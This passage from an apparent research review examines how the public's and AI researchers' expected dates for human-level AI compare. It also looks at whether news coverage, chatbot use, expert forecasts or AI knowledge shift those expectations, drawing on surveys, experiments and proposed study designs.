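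Only the first three rows span ChatGPT's release. In the fourth row, the public's answer stayed level while the researchers' date moved another five years earlier, so the gap almost certainly narrowed because the researchers' estimate changed.

In 2022 nobody asked the public for a date, so the change around ChatGPT's release has to be inferred less directly. Public First's American median in March 2023 was about 2029. For the gap to have stayed the same, the public would also have had to move thirteen years, from about 2042. That seems unlikely, because *High-level machine intelligence* recorded that Americans in 2018 gave a median 54% chance of such machines by 2028. They would have had to become much more sceptical over the next four years and then change their minds again within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

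The small shift in AIMS suggests that the public may have moved slightly in the same direction as researchers. If so, the gap between them narrowed by somewhat less than thirteen years. All of the narrowing must have come from researchers, because the public could have contributed only if people had started expecting human-level AI later, and none of the American results suggests that they did.

The larger shift in years among researchers doesn't show that they paid attention to ChatGPT and the public didn't, because the researchers' date was 37 years away in 2022 and had more room to move. A group whose median is only six years away can't bring it forward by thirteen, though its members can start answering "already". Comparing proportions is fairer to the public, but a gap remains. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' wait fell by about a third, compared with about a tenth for the American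 public on the rough calculation for sentient AI.

It is not known whether the public's expected date for human-level AI has changed since 2024. In LEAP, the public's view of AI's likely impact barely moved between 2025 and 2026, but its members are practised volunteers and that question wasn't about human-level AI. Ordinary polls show opinion on jobs changing quickly. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a smaller rise over the past year, from 73% to 79%, and a 13-point rise among adults under 30. People who now expect AI to take more jobs may also expect it to match humans sooner, or they may have concluded that it can take jobs without being nearly as capable as the people who do them.

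## Media coverage, chatbot use and what people expect

Few members of the public will have read a survey of AI researchers, so their dates for human-level AI must come from other sources, probably news stories, films or conversations with chatbots. News about AI and use of chatbots have both grown since 2022, but that doesn't show that heavy readers or users give different dates from everyone else. Even if they do, the reading or use may not be the cause, because someone who already finds technology exciting will probably read more about AI, use it more and expect more of it.

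The growth in media coverage and chatbot use is fairly well documented. Hardly anyone has compared when heavy and light chatbot users expect human-level AI, and no experiment seems to have measured how news or chatbots change the date people expect.

### How much people see of AI

Public First's polls showed that Americans' use of ChatGPT rose quickly between 2023 and 2024. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 52% of US adults were using ChatGPT or a similar language model by March 2025.

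Some later figures are higher, but they count different things. In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans about AI tools of any kind, including voice assistants and recommendation systems. It found that 81% had used AI, 48% used it at least weekly and 18% used it daily. (A heading in YouGov's article wrongly says that more than four in five use AI every day; the 81% is the share who have ever used it.) In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll, 46% used AI tools at least weekly and 44% had used them little or not at all, according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by the polling firm Bryson Gillette.

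People also use chatbots for very different things. About half of the users in Rainie's survey said they mainly used them for informal personal learning, and only 24% said they mainly used them for work. YouGov found that 19% of Americans had used a chatbot to look for recipes. Someone who asks for a recipe sees little of what the same model could do in a day of programming, so two regular users could form quite different ideas of how close AI is to matching people.

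Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 95% of US adults have heard or read at least a little about AI. This makes the effect of coverage hard to study. Because almost no one has seen none, researchers can only compare people who have seen a lot with people who have seen less.

In the most recent poll to measure attention to AI news, 69% of US adults said they had followed reports that leading AI firms wanted slower development and closer oversight. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for the poll, which ended on 20 September 2026, and The Straits Times reported the result in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The newspaper doesn't report a question about when AI will match humans, and this news could shift people's expectations in either direction. Some may conclude that the companies are worried because human-level AI is close, while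 others may expect a slowdown to delay it.

### Forecasts in the news

To judge whether media coverage explains the public's early dates, we would want to know which dates appear in it. Large studies of AI news seem to have examined other questions. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) analysed English-language articles about language models from 703 outlets. It describes their topics and tone, and how the number of articles varied by time and place after ChatGPT's release. It found a reserved tone in coverage of regulation and security. These results don't show how often journalists gave a date for AGI, or whose date it was.

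*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites two British studies. The title of one, from 2018, describes British coverage of AI as "an industry-led debate", and the title of the other mentions "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" in UK news. If companies supply many of the stories, readers may see company leaders' forecasts more often than those of ordinary researchers. But an analysis of articles can't show what readers concluded from them.

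Some articles mention a forecast without the details a reader would need to judge it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news item, reports that technology leaders have predicted human-level AI within the decade, but it doesn't name them or define the term. The Straits Times article mentions an Anthropic scientist who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate implies some chance of extremely powerful AI by 2036, although the article gives no date for such a system.

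Two examples are too few to show what coverage is like in general. A useful content analysis would take a random sample of articles and record each predicted date, who gave it, what kind of AI it referred to and whether the article also mentioned a later forecast. Adamczewski's count of the dates quoted in research papers came close to this, but nobody seems to have done the same for newspapers or television.

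One survey result suggests that the public thinks experts expect fast progress. When Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans to guess the researchers' date for AI with subjective experience, the median guess was fifteen years too early. Coverage that favours bold forecasts could produce a guess like that. Yet the median of the Americans' own dates was 2050, the same as their guess for other members of the public, so they can't simply have adopted the date they attributed to experts.

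### Do people who follow AI expect it sooner?

The closest evidence comes from the AIMS survey of US adults, though it asked about sentient AI rather than human-level AI. The survey also measured how often people read or watch content about AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that this was the strongest predictor of people's views, including the chance they gave of sentient AI within 100 years. People who saw more of this content thought sentience more likely (coefficients of 0.211 and 0.197).

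This may not tell us much about human-level AI, since a machine could be very capable without being sentient. People could also come to think sentient AI is more likely within 100 years without expecting it sooner, because someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 could both call it very likely in that period.

Causation could also run in either direction. Films about robots with feelings may persuade people that such robots are coming, but people who already find the idea plausible are more likely to watch them. The phrase "content about AI" could include both science fiction and financial news, and there is no separate estimate for either.

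The Future of Life Institute's poll could provide more direct evidence. Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 adults where they got information about AI, how often they used it and when they expected "Expert-level" AI. Social media, traditional news media and science communicators were the most common sources of information. But the firm's published slides don't break down the expected dates by source of information or by how often people used AI. The firm could fill much of this gap by publishing those two tables from the answers it already has.

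Before answering questions about the benefits and risks of "Superhuman" AI, the poll's respondents read that many AI researchers believe it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Even so, few thought Expert-level AI would quickly lead to Superhuman AI. The forecast didn't persuade most respondents, but we can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group that didn't read it.

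### Giving people a date

An experiment can separate the effect of reading a forecast from differences between people who read forecasts and people who don't. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2018 survey of Americans, ran one in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults, which they summarize in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group saw no date.

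Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. The date they had read made no meaningful difference to these estimates. People who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner, according to UC Merced. This suggests that a reminder of recent progress may affect predictions slightly more than a specific date does.

A simple model shows how little weight people must have given to the forecast. Suppose each person's new date is an average of their old date and the one they read, where *w* is the weight on the forecast:

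new date = (1 − *w*) × old date + *w* × date in the text

Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups' original dates should be about the same on average. If people moved a fraction *w* of the way towards their group's forecast, the 2026 and 2060 groups should end up 34*w* years apart. If they moved a tenth of the way, the gap would be 3.4 years.

Each group had about 610 people. Assuming their answers had a standard deviation of 15 years, Menon and Zhang had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.4 years, which corresponds to a weight of 7%. On that assumption, people probably moved less than a tenth of the way, and possibly not at all.

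The effect on worry was also small. UC Merced's news item reports that only the group that read "2060" was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group, and suggests that the distant date may have seemed more credible. This doesn't support the item's opening claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. When Menon and Zhang combined all three groups, concern about unemployment rose modestly, but support for policies such as job retraining and a universal basic income didn't change.

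This is the best evidence on whether a published forecast influences people's expectations, and it points to a weak effect. But Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, so their results don't show that people rejected the forecast for AI itself. Someone could accept that transformative AI will arrive in 2026 and still expect hospitals to employ nurses until 2050, because employers take time to adopt new technology and patients may prefer human nurses.

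The experiment also tested only one short text. By March 2024 many respondents must already have seen predictions about AI, so one more might have had little effect. Years of headlines could have a larger effect, which this kind of experiment would not detect. The readers Walsh surveyed had also just read an article about AI's progress, but he had no comparison group. He could have tested the article's effect directly by asking a random half of them for a date before they read it.

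### An hour at Harvard

A live argument may be more persuasive than a paragraph in a survey. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

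About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
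|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

An hour of argument may change newcomers' minds, but there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge this. They see the rise in people's confidence as a sign that those people really had updated their beliefs, though people could also feel more confident just because the speaker was persuasive.

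The answers from before the talk make a lasting effect look less likely. People who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who had barely heard them. If exposure permanently raised estimates by as much as the talk did, the first group should have started higher. The effect of such arguments may fade, or it may be that only unusually worried newcomers choose to spend an evening at a talk about human extinction, which would hide a real difference between the groups. A second survey a few months later would have helped show whether the effect fades.

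Kestin and Soares didn't ask people when they expected superhuman AI, and a person's estimate of the risk can rise without changing when they expect it to arrive. For example, someone who expected superhuman AI in 2045 and thought it would be safe could leave the talk still expecting it in 2045 but thinking it dangerous.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring when people expect AGI. It describes a survey in which AI experts rated the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" before and after a reading. But the survey didn't cover the public, and the statement combines two judgements. A person who stops agreeing with it may now expect AGI sooner, or may have decided that a distant danger is worth worrying about.

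### Knowing more about AI

Media coverage and chatbot use could also teach people about AI, and so affect when they expect it to reach human level. The polls measure this knowledge either by asking people how much they know or by testing them, and the two methods give different results.

In Sweden, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge. Compared with people who rated it as low, those who rated it as high had 2.78 times the odds of being "optimists" rather than part of the small group that doubted nearly every effect of AI. They weren't significantly more likely to be optimists rather than "ambivalents", who expected serious harm as well as benefits. So people who rated their knowledge higher tended to expect AI to have important effects, but this doesn't show that they expected those effects soon.

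Fors Connolly and colleagues predicted that knowledge would be related to when people expected AI's effects, but not to whether they expected them. They found nearly the reverse. Among respondents who gave dates, self-rated knowledge had almost no correlation with the date for machines that can do all jobs (0.019). Of the six dates, it correlated significantly only with the one for uncontrollable superintelligence, which people who rated their knowledge higher put slightly later (0.144).

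Even that correlation may be due largely to age. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower (a correlation of −0.314) and expected superintelligence earlier (−0.190). We can estimate the link between knowledge and dates among people of the same age with the standard formula for a partial correlation:

(0.144 − 0.314 × 0.190) / √[(1 − 0.314²) × (1 − 0.190²)] ≈ 0.09

This is a rough figure, because the correlations come from overlapping but different sets of respondents. With a little over 300 people giving a date for superintelligence, a correlation of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The Swedish data therefore give little reason to think that people's self-rated knowledge makes their dates earlier or later.

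Bryson Gillette, which ran the poll for the Future of Life Institute, tested people's knowledge by asking whether and when AI could do each of 16 things. It also asked whether expert-level AI will be developed or something will prevent it. The last column of this table excludes people who weren't sure.

| Group of US adults, autumn 2025 | Will be developed | Will be prevented | "Developed", among those with an opinion |
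|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 86% | 8% | 91% |
| Moderate test score | 74% | 16% | 82% |
| Low test score | 59% | 26% | 69% |
| Say they have no knowledge | 65% | 13% | 83% |
| Say they have a basic understanding | 76% | 12% | 86% |
| Say they have working knowledge | 78% | 15% | 84% |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 25% | 74% |

People with higher test scores were much more likely to expect Expert-level AI, but self-rated knowledge showed no such pattern. People who claimed no knowledge were often undecided. Among those with an opinion, people who claimed the most knowledge were the least likely to expect Expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette also notes that frequent users and self-described experts tended to have views on regulation similar to low scorers'. Asking people how much they know about AI may measure their confidence more than their knowledge.

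Chatbot use doesn't seem to explain the difference between high and moderate scorers, because both groups used AI about as often as adults overall. Low scorers were more likely never to have used it (29%). Education would account for only two or three of the 27 points between high and low scorers. About 53% of high scorers and 22% of low scorers had been to college, and college-educated people were 8 points more likely than others to expect Expert-level AI.

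A more serious problem is that the test partly measures how capable people think AI is. For many of the 16 items, the correct answer was that AI can already do the task described. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would get these wrong and would probably also doubt that Expert-level AI is coming. On other items, an enthusiast would lose points for thinking AI already has real emotions or can run a successful company. Still, people's scores might be linked to whether they expect advanced AI even if learning about AI changed nobody's expectations.

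The answers about development don't give a date either. Someone who expects Expert-level AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2075 would both choose "developed". Someone could also choose "prevented" because they expect the government to step in, even if they think engineers could otherwise build it next year.

The best evidence on how technical knowledge relates to expected dates is still the 2018 survey, in which Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat lower chances of HLMI by each year than others did. *High-level machine intelligence* also reports that people with computing or programming experience were more supportive of developing it, so supporting a technology doesn't necessarily mean expecting it soon.

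Using AI also doesn't teach people much about how it works. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 41% of daily users knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model), compared with 34% of all Americans. Age made a much bigger difference, with 60% of Generation Z and 18% of baby boomers answering correctly. Younger people also use AI more, so age may explain some of the small advantage among daily users.

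### What using a chatbot might do

Using chatbots could plausibly lead people to expect AGI sooner. A program that chats fluently can seem close to a person, particularly out loud, and 65% of the users in Rainie's survey had held a spoken conversation with one. Use could just as plausibly lead people to expect AGI later, because regular users see chatbots invent facts or lose track of a long task, which people who only read about them may not. Or use may have no effect, and people who already expect AGI soon may be keener to try chatbots.

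The available data can't settle whether using chatbots affects when people expect human-level AI. YouGov found that use falls with age, so if the effect were large, young and old people should give very different dates. But in Public First's 2023 poll, the youngest and oldest adults with an opinion gave similar dates. This is only slight evidence against a large effect, because other differences between the age groups could have hidden one. Total use also rose over the following year without any visible change in the public's dates.

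Even a table comparing the dates that chatbot users and non-users expect could mislead. Suppose 60% of people who are about to start using chatbots expect human-level AI by 2035, compared with 45% of people who won't use them. If seeing the chatbots' faults then lowers the users' figure by 15 points, both groups will be at 45%. A pollster who surveyed them at that point would find no difference and might conclude that chatbot use doesn't affect expectations, although it had changed the minds of about one user in seven.

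To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know what people expected before they started, and would ideally decide at random who starts.

| Explanation | Future users' dates before they start | Effect of randomly assigned use |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots seem nearly human | Same as other people's | Earlier dates |
| Use reveals their faults | Same as other people's | Later dates |
| Believers are keener to use them | Already earlier | No change |

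More than one could be true, in which case the two columns would show how much each contributes. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could fill in the first column. It would give weaker evidence on the second, because people may start using a chatbot in the same month that an impressive new model appears in the news. Comparing these new users with people who didn't start that month would reduce this problem.

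We found no panel study or experiment that measures how chatbot use affects when people expect human-level AI, though one may exist. Research on use has often focused on work. Matthias Haslberger of the University of St. Gallen, for example, asks whether using generative AI makes people more or less concerned about disruption to jobs. That concern could change independently of the date people expect, since a user might decide that AI will soon be very capable and also that it will make their own job easier.

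A simple experiment could test whether using a chatbot changes when people expect human-level AI. Researchers could offer a random half of a sample free access to a leading chatbot, with a few suggested tasks each week, and three months later ask everyone when they expect human-level AI. Some people would ignore the offer, and some in the other half would use a chatbot anyway. Suppose that 70% of those offered access and 30% of the others become regular users, and that 46% and 50% respectively expect human-level AI by 2035. The offer has then lowered that share by 4 percentage points. But it has turned only 40% of people into regular users, so the estimated effect on them is −4 / 0.4, or −10 points, as long as the offer influenced expectations only by getting people to use the chatbot.

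To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, the researchers would need about 2,450 people in each half, or 4,900 in total. Large polling panels can supply that many, but finding people with little experience of AI would be harder in late 2026, since four in five Americans have now used it in some form. It may be more practical to recruit existing users and randomly assign half to keep asking for recipes and summaries and half to give a current model a full day's work.
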